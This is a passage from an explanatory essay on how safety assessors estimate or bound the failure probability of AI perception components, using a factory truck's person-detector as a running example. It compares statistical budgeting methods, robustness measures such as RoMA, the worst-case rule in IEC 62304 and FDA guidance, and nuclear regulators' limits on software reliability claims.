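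The objection is much stronger for a fleet, though. Over the same four years, 10,000 trucks would collect 3.5×10⁸ failure-free hours, which satisfies Annex D for SIL 3. All 10,000 would then fail on the morning of 29 February. The hours are not independent, because every truck has the same date as an input, and none of the recorded hours fell on a 29 February. A statistician can fairly reply that the mathematics is sound and its conditions were not met, but that does not help an assessor who hasn't thought of the calendar.

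To test for a fault that depends on the date, somebody has to read the code, notice that it uses the date, and set the clock forward during the tests. Ladkin and Littlewood agree that an assessor usually needs such knowledge of the program's design. Measuring the probability therefore relies on some of the same work as strict development. An assessor who can learn little about how a program works inside has less reason to trust a count of its successes.

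Daniels and Tudor also cite a study of a numerical library in which all the known defects were in about 20 percent of the components. A failure therefore suggests that the component responsible contains more faults, and they know of no failure model that takes this into account. This is another reason to keep a failure in the record after the developers have corrected its cause.

Critics of this view are less convincing when they treat these examples as a reason to give up on probability. As Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011, people who disagree about whether proof, strict rules or testing gives better assurance are disagreeing about how often the systems will fail. They can't settle that without estimating it somehow. A calculation that shows little ground for confidence is also useful, because designers can respond by adding a backup or accepting a less demanding target, as they did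 at Sizewell B.

### Measuring the person-detector

Some of this is easier for the detector than for hand-written code. Testers who place a dummy in the aisle know it is there, so they can recognise a miss without a written definition of a person. The detector's parameters are fixed, so earlier pictures do not affect how it processes later ones. Its failures may also be frequent enough to measure. If it misses 20 of 10,000 people, the developers can say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate on pictures of that kind is below 2.9×10⁻³.

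Testers also don't have to guess how misses cluster if they count each whole approach as one demand and record only whether the truck stopped in time. It then doesn't matter whether the detector missed the dummy in one picture or in ten consecutive ones. If misses cluster so badly that the truck fails to stop on one approach in 500, 1,500 approaches have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one such failure. To support a figure of 6×10⁻⁵ per approach, testers need the full 50,000 approaches, with no failures and no retraining of the detector during the test.

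The approaches also have to resemble the ones the truck will encounter in service, which is harder to achieve for the detector than for the braking rule. A realistic mix of distances, speeds and loads is enough for the rule, but the detector needs a realistic mix of people, clothes, postures, light and dirt on the lens, and nobody has a list of everything that matters. Pushing the same dummy into the same aisle 50,000 times would mostly repeat one test, and if that dummy is upright, the results would provide almost no evidence about whether the detector would detect the mechanic lying on the floor.

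## The view that an AI component should get a share of the permitted failure rate

Before anyone tests the person-detector by pushing a dummy into the aisle, its developers know that it misses about 20 people in 10,000. Some engineers would use a figure like this directly in the safety calculation. They would treat the detector as another part that sometimes fails, like the brake, and allot it a share of the permitted failure rate.

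### A trained network as a fitted curve

Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that an AI component should get a share of the permitted failure rate. Braband works for the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the inspection company TÜV Rheinland. They compare training a neural network to fitting a straight line to a set of points. The line rarely passes through every point, but a statistician can estimate how far from it new points are likely to fall. A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers where a line has two, but it is still a curve fitted to data. It will sometimes be wrong even if nobody made a mistake, so the safety calculation should include the probability of a wrong answer.

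Engineers leave ordinary software out of that calculation because they assume that strict development has made its contribution negligible. Braband and Schäbe keep the normal assessment for the rest of the system, but they count the network's wrong answers among the random dangerous failures. The sum becomes

probability of dangerous failure ≈ hardware contribution + AI contribution

In the fenced aisle, the truck may fail to stop on at most 5×10⁻⁴ of demands. Suppose the designer gives the detector half of that, or 2.5×10⁻⁴, which leaves the same amount for the brake. A brake tested every six months fails on 4.4×10⁻⁴ of demands, so technicians have to test it every three months, which doubles the inspections and lowers the figure to 2.2×10⁻⁴. Even then, a detector that misses 2×10⁻³ of people fails at eight times its share, if one miss means one failed stop.

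"Random" is a slightly odd word for these errors, because they are systematic under the definitions in IEC 61508. The only random part is which picture comes next.

Braband and Schäbe attach conditions, which they illustrate with four small data sets that the statistician Anscombe constructed in 1973. All four give the same fitted line and summary statistics to two decimal places, so someone who looked only at the statistics would accept them all. In the first set, the points scatter around the line as expected. In the second, they follow a curve, so a straight line is the wrong model. In the third, one stray point tilts the line, and in the fourth, a single remote point determines its slope.

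For a learned component, this means that the model must be able to represent the true relationship, the training data must represent real use, and the developers must have a way to detect outliers and a measure of fit that suits the task. The first condition is easier to meet than it looks, because a theorem shows that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is large enough. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right network, and Braband and Schäbe add that nobody can show in general that a continuous function separates the classes.

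The condition on outliers is hard to apply to the truck, because a mislabelled image and an image of a mechanic lying on the floor may each appear as a single outlier. Removing the mislabelled image improves the detector, but removing the image of the mechanic discards the kind of case in which the detector is likely to fail.

### The two-class example

To show how the budget works, Braband and Schäbe describe a system that measures one number for each object and sorts the objects into "left" and "right". The measurements in each class follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The system calls an object "right" if its measurement is above a threshold z. If it is dangerous to call a left object "right", the probability of a dangerous error is

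α = 1 − Φ((z − m) ÷ σ)

Here m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the left class, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the mean.

The system has to learn m and σ from examples, so both are uncertain. Braband and Schäbe replace each with a pessimistic confidence limit, which has a probability γ of not being pessimistic enough. They then count α + 2γ towards the AI's share of the permitted failure rate. A SIL 1 function may fail on up to 0.1 of demands. They allow 0.05 for the hardware and 0.05 for the AI, and use up the AI's share by setting α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

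If the designer knew m and σ exactly, the threshold would have to be 1.96 standard deviations above the mean. With only 50 examples of left objects, the pessimistic limits raise it to about 2.85 sample standard deviations above the mean. The shortage of data therefore causes more false alarms, because the system calls more right objects "left".

At SIL 4, the limit for the whole function is 10⁻⁴. The same split gives α = 2.5×10⁻⁵, which puts the threshold 4.06 standard deviations from the mean, even if m and σ are known. At that distance, the result depends heavily on the exact shape of the curve. A logistic curve with the same mean and standard deviation as a normal curve looks much like it, with 2.8 percent of its area beyond 1.96 standard deviations, against 2.5 percent for the normal curve. But beyond 4.06 standard deviations, the logistic curve has 6.3×10⁻⁴ of its area, which is 25 times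 α. A sample of 100 measurements would seldom be enough to tell which curve is right.

Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because they assume that they know the true model. They end by challenging other researchers to take points in a plane that belong to two classes, with no knowledge of how the points arose, and state what assumptions would allow a safety argument acceptable under an existing standard. They also doubt that designers can always meet the conditions, and suggest that a simple conventional system could check the AI's dangerous decisions instead.

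### A budget for a driverless train

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) apply the idea to a driverless freight train in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*. They allow the obstacle detector 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3, and assume that an obstacle or a badly degraded picture occurs twice a day.

Each detection module has two channels, a neural network and a conventional image-processing program, and reports an obstacle if either one does. The paper concludes from published results that both kinds of channel currently miss at least 2 percent of obstacles, and it uses 4 percent in its example. If the channels fail independently, the module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of obstacles. At two obstacles a day, this is 1.3×10⁻⁴ misses per hour, over a thousand times the limit. (The paper prints 6×10⁻⁵, which does not follow from its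 inputs.) With three modules, and a train that brakes unless all three report a clear track, the rate falls to 3.4×10⁻¹⁰ per hour, about 1/300 of the limit.

That last figure holds only if all six channels fail independently. If they all missed the same 4 percent of obstacles, the rate would be 3.3×10⁻³ per hour, ten million times higher. Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test of independence but report no results from it.

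They also propose a way to look for kinds of obstacle that the network can't recognise at all. Testers sort the images it does recognise into classes, then draw images at random from a large collection until every class has turned up. They then calculate how many more draws would very probably reveal a hidden class of a given frequency. If none appears in those draws, any hidden class is probably rarer than that. The test covers only what is in the collection, so it can't reveal a problem with fallen trees at dusk if nobody photographed one.

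Unlike Braband and Schäbe, they call the network's errors systematic. They turn to UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, because the European railway standard EN 50129 lets designers claim credit for duplicate channels only against random hardware faults. They read UL 4600 as allowing systematic errors in the failure model.

### A formula from the standard for sensors

A laser scanner that guards a machine also gives readings that vary with dust, light and the surface it is pointed at. IEC TS 62998-1, a 2019 specification for sensors that protect people, deals with this variation by setting a minimum share of readings that must be within a safe range. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, suggest using the same rule for a learned component:

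P > 1 − L/D

P is the share of outputs within the safe range, L is the highest permitted number of dangerous failures per hour, and D is the number of times per hour that the function has to act. The value of P for SIL 3, taken from the specification, is 1 − 2.5×10⁻⁸, so at most one output in 40 million may be outside the range. With L at 10⁻⁷, this corresponds to a D of four. On a floor where 40 people an hour cross the truck's path, the limit under the formula would be one output in 400 million.

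In their example, a network measures distance with normally distributed errors. The range has to extend about 5.6 standard deviations in each direction to contain all but one reading in 40 million. If the standard deviation is 10 centimetres, the designer can allow for errors of up to 56 centimetres by making the truck brake that much earlier.

This method is easy to apply, and it works well for the many small errors that a distance-measuring network makes. It doesn't work when the network fails to detect the person, because there is then no distance measurement. A bell curve fitted to thousands of errors of a few centimetres can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Morikawa and Matsubara report no test of the method. They rate it as one of the two cheapest options they compare, but acknowledge that engineers have little experience with it and that each industry would have to discuss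 whether it applies.

### Combining use with robustness

A group led from the University of Liverpool estimates the probability of error from the network's behaviour and makes no assumption that its errors follow a bell curve. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, introduced the method. A longer paper by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, develops it for images and robots. They divide all possible inputs into small cells and calculate

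probability of error per input = the sum, over all cells, of (chance that an input falls in the cell) × (share of the cell that the network gets wrong)

This is Ray and Thakkar's sum over failing inputs, with cells in place of single inputs. The chance that an input falls in each cell comes from the operational profile, which they estimate by fitting a smooth curve to operating data. They test random inputs within each cell to find the share that the network gets wrong. They make the cells smaller than the gap between examples with different labels, so that every input in a cell should have the same correct answer.

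They demonstrate the method on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, much like the one in Braband and Schäbe's paper, with two kinds of points scattered over a square divided into 62,500 cells. The network got 1.8 percent of the test points wrong. On average it got 0.3 percent of each cell wrong, but weighting the cells by use raised this to 0.49 percent, because many of the points fell near the boundary between the classes, where the network made most of its mistakes. Of these three error rates, only the weighted one is an estimate of how often the network will fail in use.

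The estimate depends on how the method treats cells that contain no examples. These cells have no labels, so Zhao and colleagues take the network's majority answer in each one as correct. If the network gives the same wrong answer throughout such a cell, the method counts no errors there. They acknowledge this, and suggest paying people to label examples in cells where they suspect this problem.

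Dividing up all possible camera images is impossible, so for images the method samples only around existing pictures. If none of those pictures shows a mechanic on the floor, the estimate leaves out that case.

Their image tests include a detector for an underwater inspection vehicle. They count only the frame in which an object first appears, so that they can treat the inputs as independent. This is a sensible way to avoid runs of misses, but it means the estimate does not cover whether the detector keeps track of the object afterwards.

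In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues also studied a real ground vehicle that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. They trained one version of its detector normally and another on deliberately disturbed pictures, which usually makes a network more robust. Average precision, a standard score for detectors, was 0.98 for the first version and about 0.81 for the second. They warn that such a large loss can make the detector less reliable overall, even if small disturbances affect it less.

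### RoMA and the two-stage certificate

RoMA, a method from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, measures only robustness. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, want to know how often a small random disturbance, such as a scratch on the lens, will make a network change a correct answer. They exclude deliberate attacks. The method has four steps:

1. Take a picture that the network classifies correctly and make several hundred copies with small random changes.
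2. For each copy, record the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong label.
3. Check whether these scores follow a bell curve. If not, apply a mathematical transformation that often makes them do so.
4. Calculate from the curve how often the score would exceed a chosen limit.

In one example the scores have a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The limit of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the network withstands about 96 percent of disturbances to that picture.

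Levy and Katz use a curve because the errors are usually too rare to count directly. Before the transformation, only 1,282 of 10,000 test images gave normally distributed scores. Levy and Katz say the check in step 3 guarantees a sound result, which seems too strong for very small probabilities. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to six standard deviations from the mean, but several hundred scores rarely include one much beyond three. The check therefore has no scores that could reveal a departure from the bell curve that far out.

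*Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) compares RoMA with an exact method on networks small enough for both, and the results agree to within 1 percent. This is good evidence for robustness scores of 95 or 99 percent, but not for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, which is ten million times smaller than a 1 percent error.

Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, scored each of ten categories of small photographs by averaging RoMA's results across 100 pictures. The scores ranged from 99.52 percent for cats and ships to 99.91 percent for aeroplanes, with an error tolerance of 5 percent. The averages included only pictures that the network had classified correctly before they were disturbed. The network misclassified about 6.3 percent of undisturbed test pictures, and the scores do not reflect those errors. If the truck's detector were scored this way, missing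 a mechanic in a perfectly clear picture would not lower its score.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose using these tools for legal certification. A public authority sets the acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which it applies. The developer then uses RoMA and gRoMA to calculate an upper bound on the actual probability, and the system passes if that bound is no higher than the acceptable probability. The developer repeats the test after a major update, and anyone with access to the system can repeat it without seeing the network's internal workings.

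They illustrate this with a car's emergency braking system. They divide its limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour among glare, lens damage and electronic noise according to how often each occurs, but report no measurements. The limit is per hour, while RoMA's result is per disturbed picture. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, so if every misjudged picture counted as a failure, the limit would be 2.8×10⁻¹⁴ per picture.

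Levy and Perl note that developers can calculate the necessary sample size in advance from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true value. For scores between 0 and 1, a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99 percent confidence requires about 2.3×10¹⁸ samples, which would take about 73,000 years at a million samples per second. They accept that the bound is very conservative. They also warn that random sampling can miss a narrow region of catastrophic errors, which could lead developers to certify an unsafe system.

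The first stage is the more useful part of the proposal. It requires someone to state the acceptable failure rate before seeing the results, and it would work equally well if the second stage used staged approaches with dummies instead of RoMA.

| Proposal | What it measures | What it assumes about rare errors | Figures so far | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braband and Schäbe | Error rate of a fitted model | The assumed curve is right beyond the threshold | Worked example only, 0.05 | 10⁻⁴ per demand for a whole SIL 4 function |
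| Gleirscher and colleagues | Missed obstacles per channel | Six channels fail independently | 0.04 per channel, from published ranges | 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| Morikawa and Matsubara | Share of outputs outside a safe range | Errors are normal out to 5.6 standard deviations | None | 2.5×10⁻⁸ per output |
| Zhao and colleagues | Errors per input, weighted by use | No consistent errors where there are no examples | 4.9×10⁻³ on points in a square | Depends on the system |
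| Levy and Perl | Answers changed by random disturbances | Scores follow a bell curve, if necessary after transformation | 9×10⁻⁴ to 4.8×10⁻³, from gRoMA | 10⁻⁹ per hour |

### Six misses in a row

All these methods start from single outputs, but the truck fails only if it misses somebody for so long that it brakes too late. Suppose it takes ten pictures a second and can still brake in time after missing a person in five consecutive pictures, but not after missing one in six. On a badly lit factory floor, the detector misses 1 percent of people per picture.

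If the misses are independent, the probability of six in a row is 0.01⁶, or 10⁻¹². A run can start at any of the 36,000 pictures in an hour, so such runs occur about 4×10⁻⁸ times per hour with a person in view, which is within the SIL 3 band.

Now suppose that a miss is followed by another miss 90 percent of the time, because the person looks much the same a tenth of a second later. The detector still misses 360 of the 36,000 pictures, but the misses now come in runs that average ten pictures, so there are 36 runs an hour. The probability that a run reaches six misses is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. The truck therefore brakes too late about 21 times per hour with a person in view.

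| Chance that a miss is followed by another | Runs of six or more misses, per hour with a person in view |
|---|---|
| 1 percent (independent) | 4×10⁻⁸ |
| 10 percent | 0.003 |
| 50 percent | 5.6 |
| 90 percent | 21 |

The miss rate per picture is 1 percent in every row. For the failure rate to stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the chance that a second miss follows the first can be at most about 1.2 percent, so the misses must be almost perfectly independent. Developers can easily check this by labelling the people in some video and counting how often one miss follows another. The result is unlikely to be anywhere near 1 percent.

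Even this calculation may overstate the detector's reliability, because it assumes that after any run of misses, the detector has the same chance of finding the person in the next picture. The 1 percent miss rate could also come from a detector that always finds 99 people in 100 and never finds the other one, no matter how many pictures it gets.

### Objections and replies

The main objection to this view is that an error rate on test data is not a rate of dangerous failures, and the frame calculation supports this objection. To convert one rate into the other, an engineer needs to know how often people appear, which misses are dangerous, how misses cluster, and whether the test pictures resemble the site. Braband and Schäbe agree that developers can't simply count classification errors, and would weight each error by its importance. They admit that this may be difficult with large amounts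 of complex data.

People may also trust the number too much once it is in the calculation. The brake's 4.4×10⁻⁴ is based on millions of hours of operation, while a detector's 2.5×10⁻⁴ may be based on a bell curve fitted to a few hundred scores. Yet both appear in the same column, and people will add them together.

Supporters can reply that leaving the detector out of the sum is the same as giving it a failure probability of zero, which is known to be wrong. Even an estimate with wide error bars can show that a design is not good enough. In the train example, a miss rate of 4 percent was enough to rule out a single module, and no plausible correction would have changed that conclusion.

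It is much harder to use such estimates to show that a design *is* good enough. The error rates measured so far are mostly between one in a thousand and one in ten. Ordinary testing can support a share of 0.05 in a SIL 1 function, if the tests count failures to stop rather than images in which the AI missed something. For SIL 3 and above, each of these methods reaches the target only by assuming independence or a particular curve, and most of the claimed safety comes from that assumption. Giving the AI component a share of the permitted failure rate is a sound idea, but these methods can't yet justify a very small share.

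### Who would set the figure

Braband and Schäbe would keep the usual hazard analysis for AI. They treat the control system as a black box whose safety integrity level (SIL) depends on what happens if it fails. The designer then divides the permitted failure rate between the hardware and the neural network.

Zhao and colleagues list several principles regulators use to decide how much risk is acceptable. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. British practice is to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. For many learned systems, Zhao and colleagues favour a comparison with human performance, but they found that there may be too few records of how often human divers and remote operators fail at underwater inspection. A truck manufacturer could try the same comparison with forklift drivers, whose accidents are probably better documented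 than their near misses.

Levy and Perl want a public authority to choose the figure after open debate, because the choice depends on what risk society will accept. They compare it to a speed limit, which reflects a judgement that some accidents are tolerable so that people can get around. Standards bodies would then write the agreed figures into technical standards. Levy and Perl say that no major jurisdiction has yet set such a figure for high-risk AI.

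The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the system's life (Article 9) and to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness (Article 15). Article 9 also requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. The Act doesn't specify what the thresholds should be, how confident the provider must be that the system meets them, or whether to count errors per picture, per demand or per hour. Unless a technical standard settles these questions, the company that makes the truck will both choose the threshold and run the test.

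## The view that failure should be assumed and the protection placed elsewhere

The truck's maker could also do without a threshold. It would assume the detector will fail, give it no credit in the safety calculation, and make sure something else stops the truck. Makers of medical devices have worked under a rule like this since 2006. Nuclear regulators use a milder version that gives software some credit, but only up to a limit.

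### The 100 percent rule for medical devices

IEC 62304 is the international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software, such as the program that controls an infusion pump. The 2006 edition, in passages reproduced by the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, stated that there was no agreement on how to determine the probability of software failures by traditional statistical methods. If a hazard could arise because the software did not behave as specified, makers had to assume that the probability of such a failure was 100 percent.

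The rule was part of safety classification. Software is in class A if its failure can't injure anyone, class B if it could cause a minor injury, and class C if it could cause death or serious injury. The class determines how much development work the maker has to do and document. If a pump maker could argue that its software would almost never cause a fatal overdose, the software would drop to a lower class, and the maker could skip some of the reviews and tests that were supposed to make overdoses rare. Fixing the probability of failure at 100 percent prevents this circular argument, because the class then depends on how bad the harm could be. The Johner Institute quotes Georg Heidenreich, who followed the discussions in the working group, as saying that the figure was only for classification, not for judging whether a risk was acceptable.

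Many auditors and makers nevertheless read it as a rule for all risk estimates. IEC amended the passage in 2015. Makers must still assume that the probability of a software failure is 1, but now only when determining the safety class. IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), which includes the amendment, describes the new classification as "risk-based". The maker now asks whether a software failure would still create an unacceptable risk after counting the protective measures outside the software. If a mechanical valve limits the pump's flow to a safe rate, the software can be class A no matter how badly it fails.

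For other risk estimates, the Johner Institute concludes that makers may use more realistic probabilities. Many still use the worst case for these too, partly because other guidance favors it. IEC's *Medical device software* (2009), a technical report on managing software risks, advises analysts to look for ways software could contribute to a hazardous situation rather than concentrate on estimating probability. Analysts should usually judge a software risk by the severity of the harm alone. Much of their work is tracing the events that lead from a software error to an injury and finding where something could interrupt them.

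The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, gave similar advice in 2005. It generally treated risk as severity multiplied by probability, but for software it recommended starting from the severity and assuming that the failure will occur. Probability has a small role in the guidance that replaced this, *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023). Makers must submit more documentation if a software failure could create a "probable" risk of death or serious injury, and a note explains that the word is meant to exclude purely hypothetical risks.

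The FDA has makers judge this risk before they count any protective measures, whereas under IEC 62304 they count measures outside the software first. StarFish Medical, commenting on the FDA's draft guidance, noted that the same software could therefore need different documentation under each. The software in the pump with the mechanical valve could be class A under IEC 62304 and still need the FDA's fuller set of documents.

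IEC has been trying to produce a second edition of IEC 62304 for years. Its 2019 draft, *Health software*, widened the scope from medical devices to health software in general. The draft stalled because the main parties could not agree, according to *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, a webinar from the software vendor Jama Software. IEC withdrew the project around the start of 2022. The draft had kept the sentence that sets the probability of failure to 1, and the Johner Institute complained that manufacturers tend to overlook the explanation that this applies only to classification.

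IEC circulated a new draft in 2025. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) reports that the draft replaces the three classes with two levels of rigour, the higher of which covers the old classes B and C. The draft received just under 1,500 comments. The Johner Institute does not expect a final draft before 2028 or publication before about 2029, so the 2015 text will probably apply for some time.

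### How to estimate a risk when the software term is 1

Assuming that the software fails is not the same as assuming that somebody gets hurt. Medical Device HQ's *An overview of the IEC 62304 standard and software safety classifications* calls this one of the field's most common misunderstandings. Analysts can split the probability of harm into two parts:

probability of harm = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that this situation leads to harm. *Probability of Occurrence* (2023), a question on a forum for regulatory specialists, traces the split to an annex of ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. A software failure is usually only one of the events that lead to the hazardous situation. The analyst sets the probability of that failure to 1 and estimates the probabilities of the other events.

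In the Johner Institute's example, a program displays the wrong medication, and the analyst assumes that it always does so. A hazardous situation arises only if nobody notices and the patient takes the drug, and harm follows only if the patient can't tolerate it. Suppose nurses catch nine errors in ten, so P1 is 0.1, and the drug harms one in five of the patients who take it, so P2 is 0.2. The probability of harm is then 2 percent per use.

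For the factory truck, suppose the designer adds a laser scanner with its own brake, which stops the truck when anything comes too close. The designer assumes that the person-detector fails dangerously once a year and that the laser stop fails on one demand in a thousand. If the two fail independently, which is a separate question, then

1 failure a year × 1/1,000 = 1 unprotected event in 1,000 years

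This is how often the truck drives towards somebody and nothing brakes it. If people jump aside nine times out of ten, P2 is 0.1 and the truck injures someone about once in 10,000 years. An assessor might reasonably refuse to count on people jumping aside. The result is then 1.1×10⁻⁷ per hour, which is slightly too high for SIL 3.

Assuming that the detector fails only once a year is quite a strong claim on a busy floor, although it sounds pessimistic. If 40 people an hour cross the path of a truck that runs day and night, the truck meets about 350,000 people a year. One failure a year is then one failure per 350,000 people, a lower probability than anyone may claim under IEC 61508 for a function that works on demand. If instead the detector missed people at the 0.2 percent rate from its test images, and each miss meant a failed stop, it would fail about 700 times a year. The laser stop would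 then leave about seven unprotected events every ten years.

A designer who wants to avoid any such claim has to assume the detector fails every time. In the fenced aisle, the laser stop then has to meet the requirement for the whole stopping function by itself, which is to fail on no more than one demand in 2,000. The detector may still be useful for smooth driving.

### Limits on claims in nuclear regulation

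Nuclear regulators let plant operators claim some reliability for software, but they limit how much. Under the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), an operator without a robust justification may claim a failure probability of no better than about 3×10⁻¹ per demand for a computer-based system, which means it works at most about seven times in ten.

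To claim more, the operator needs evidence that the developers did excellent work at every stage, from the specification to the final tests, and a thorough examination of the finished software by a team independent of the supplier. Even with both, ONR considers 10⁻⁴ the best figure that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system. The table gives the limits by safety class, with class 1 for the most important systems.

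| Safety class | Development techniques ONR initially expects | Claim normally acceptable at first | Best claim after full assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
| 3 | SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |

A nuclear operator who applies all the SIL 4 techniques therefore gets only the weaker end of the SIL 4 band in IEC 61508.

The limit applies to claims that the operator holds with 95 to 99 percent confidence. Engineers normally use best estimates when they model the risk of the whole plant, and ONR may in particular circumstances accept a best estimate below 10⁻⁴. ONR also allows for a lower limit if software engineering improves. The figure is therefore a judgement about current methods, and Littlewood and Strigini objected to treating any such number as a fixed limit for all systems. The figure roughly matches what a determined tester can achieve. ONR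 estimates that showing 10⁻⁴ with 99 percent confidence takes about 46,000 failure-free tests.

Regulators elsewhere take much the same position. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) sets out what eleven regulators and technical organisations from nine countries have agreed. They treat any claim below 10⁻⁴ for a single software-based system with "extreme caution". They also recommend keeping claims for complex systems low, which makes safety easier to demonstrate, and using simpler protection systems to provide the necessary risk reduction.

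Suppose a reactor's shutdown function may fail on at most one demand in ten million (10⁻⁷). The computer can contribute a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ at best, so a second system has to contribute the remaining factor of 10⁻³. ONR expects one of the systems for the most important functions to work without a computer. The task force also rules out combining weak systems to avoid the limit, such as using four programs at 10⁻¹ each in place of one good program at 10⁻⁴, even though multiplying the four probabilities also gives 10⁻⁴.

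The factory truck's original design leaves 6×10⁻⁵ for its camera, electronics and software, which is a stronger reliability claim than ONR would normally accept for any single computer-based safety system.

The table below shows what the laser stop must achieve in the fenced aisle under each assumption about the detector and its software. Each row includes the 4.4×10⁻⁴ failure probability of the truck's ordinary brake and assumes that the two channels fail independently.

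| Assumed failure probability of the detector and its software | Where the figure comes from | Highest permitted failure probability of the laser stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worst case, as in the FDA's 2005 guidance | 5×10⁻⁴ |
| 0.3 | ONR's limit without a robust justification | 1.7×10⁻³ |
| 10⁻² | The Johner Institute's figure for new, well-developed software | 0.05 |
| 10⁻⁴ | ONR's best claim for one computer-based system | 0.93 |

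Lowering the software's assumed probability of failure from 1 to 0.3 makes little difference to how reliable the laser stop must be, but with a justified claim of 10⁻², a laser stop that fails once in 20 demands would be enough. Whether a designer should assume total failure therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to justify a modest claim like 10⁻², and much less on the very small probabilities that statisticians and standards committees argue about.

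### What the assumption costs

The Johner Institute objects that assuming the worst case makes nearly every program look too dangerous to use. In the medication example, no hospital would accept harm in 2 percent of uses. Even if the maker rewrites the program, doubles the tests and proves the main routines correct, the software term stays at 1, so the estimate is still 2 percent, the same as for a careless competitor.

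It also points out that a single successful test refutes the idea that software always fails. User errors are also hard to predict, yet nobody asks manufacturers to assume that users always make them. Even Windows XP, with more than a million defects by the estimate the institute cites, averaged 300 hours between failures.

The institute itself proposes that new software developed by good practice, and tested with close to full code coverage, should fail in no more than one use in 100. Software with a good service record should do at least ten times better. These figures are plausible and not very ambitious, but the institute says a maker "should be able to assume" them and does not derive them from failure records. Anyone who uses the one-in-100 figure still needs evidence for the program in question. About 300 realistic uses without a failure would support it with 95 percent confidence,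 and many makers could run that many.

Defenders of the worst-case assumption can answer that a probability of 1 is meant as an upper bound, not an estimate, and that it is the only upper bound that needs no evidence. Good development still counts, because the amount required of the manufacturer depends on the safety class, but it doesn't lower the risk figure.

This answer works well for classification but less well for choosing between designs. If improving the software can never change the estimate, the calculation will always favour spending money on an outside barrier, even when the barrier is poor and a month of testing would prevent more injuries. This bias probably does little harm for the truck, since laser scanners are common on such vehicles, but it could do more for a program that advises doctors, where the only outside barrier may be a tired person reading a screen.

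### Where there is no outside barrier

The approach works best for machines that have a safe state. A truck can stop and a reactor can shut down, so a simple device can take over without interpreting the situation. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, and a pacemaker that switches itself off may kill the patient. If the main software in such a system fails, the backup has to keep doing the same difficult job, so it may need to be about as complex as the software it replaces.

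The Johner Institute concedes that outside measures don't work for standalone software, meaning a program that is itself the medical device. Its users can provide some protection. A pharmacist may notice an absurd dose, for example, but a doctor who gets a normal-looking report on a scan with a missed tumour has no sign of the error. Assuming that such products will fail doesn't distinguish a good design from a bad one, so it can't help anyone improve them. The maker has to go back to estimating how often the software fails.

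A barrier may also contain software. Modern laser scanners run on firmware, and the nuclear task force counts firmware and programmable logic as software. A designer who sets every software term to 1 would have to assume that the laser stop always fails too, and the calculated probability of failure would stay at 1. The rule works only if some part of the protection is simple enough for its failure probability to be estimated another way. This is why ONR wants the most important computer-based systems to be backed up by one without a computer. On the truck, the backup could be a bumper that cuts power to the motor on contact, although it would work only at low speed.

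Even with these limits, the assumption is useful for a component that nobody can specify completely. The truck's designer only needs to know that the laser beam will hit whatever is there, not which postures or clothes the detector misses or how its misses cluster.

### AI components in medical devices today

The 2015 edition of IEC 62304 has no separate rules for learned components, so the maker of a network that looks for strokes in brain scans has to assume, when classifying it, that it fails. A missed stroke can kill or disable the patient, which puts the network in class C unless something outside the software makes the risk acceptable. The class is the same whether the network finds 80 percent of strokes or 99 percent. The FDA would also expect its fuller set of documents if the risk of death or serious injury is more than hypothetical.

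The second edition may not change this much. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2 medical software changes* reports that a working draft from July 2026 covers AI in an informative annex and adds no mandatory requirements. Similarly, the nuclear task force's 2026 revision stated that its existing positions still apply to AI, including machine learning, so the caution about claims below 10⁻⁴ also covers trained networks. Few networks that interpret images would come near that figure anyway.

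Assuming a failure probability of 1 in the risk estimate itself suits a diagnostic network badly. A network that always fails has no medical benefit to weigh against the risk, and the maker usually has a measured error rate. If the network missed 5 of 100 strokes in a clinical test, that result is weak evidence by the standards of functional safety, but it is far more informative than assuming the network would miss all 100. The Johner Institute reads the 2015 text as allowing the maker to use the measured rate, provided that the test patients resemble the patients the network will be used on.

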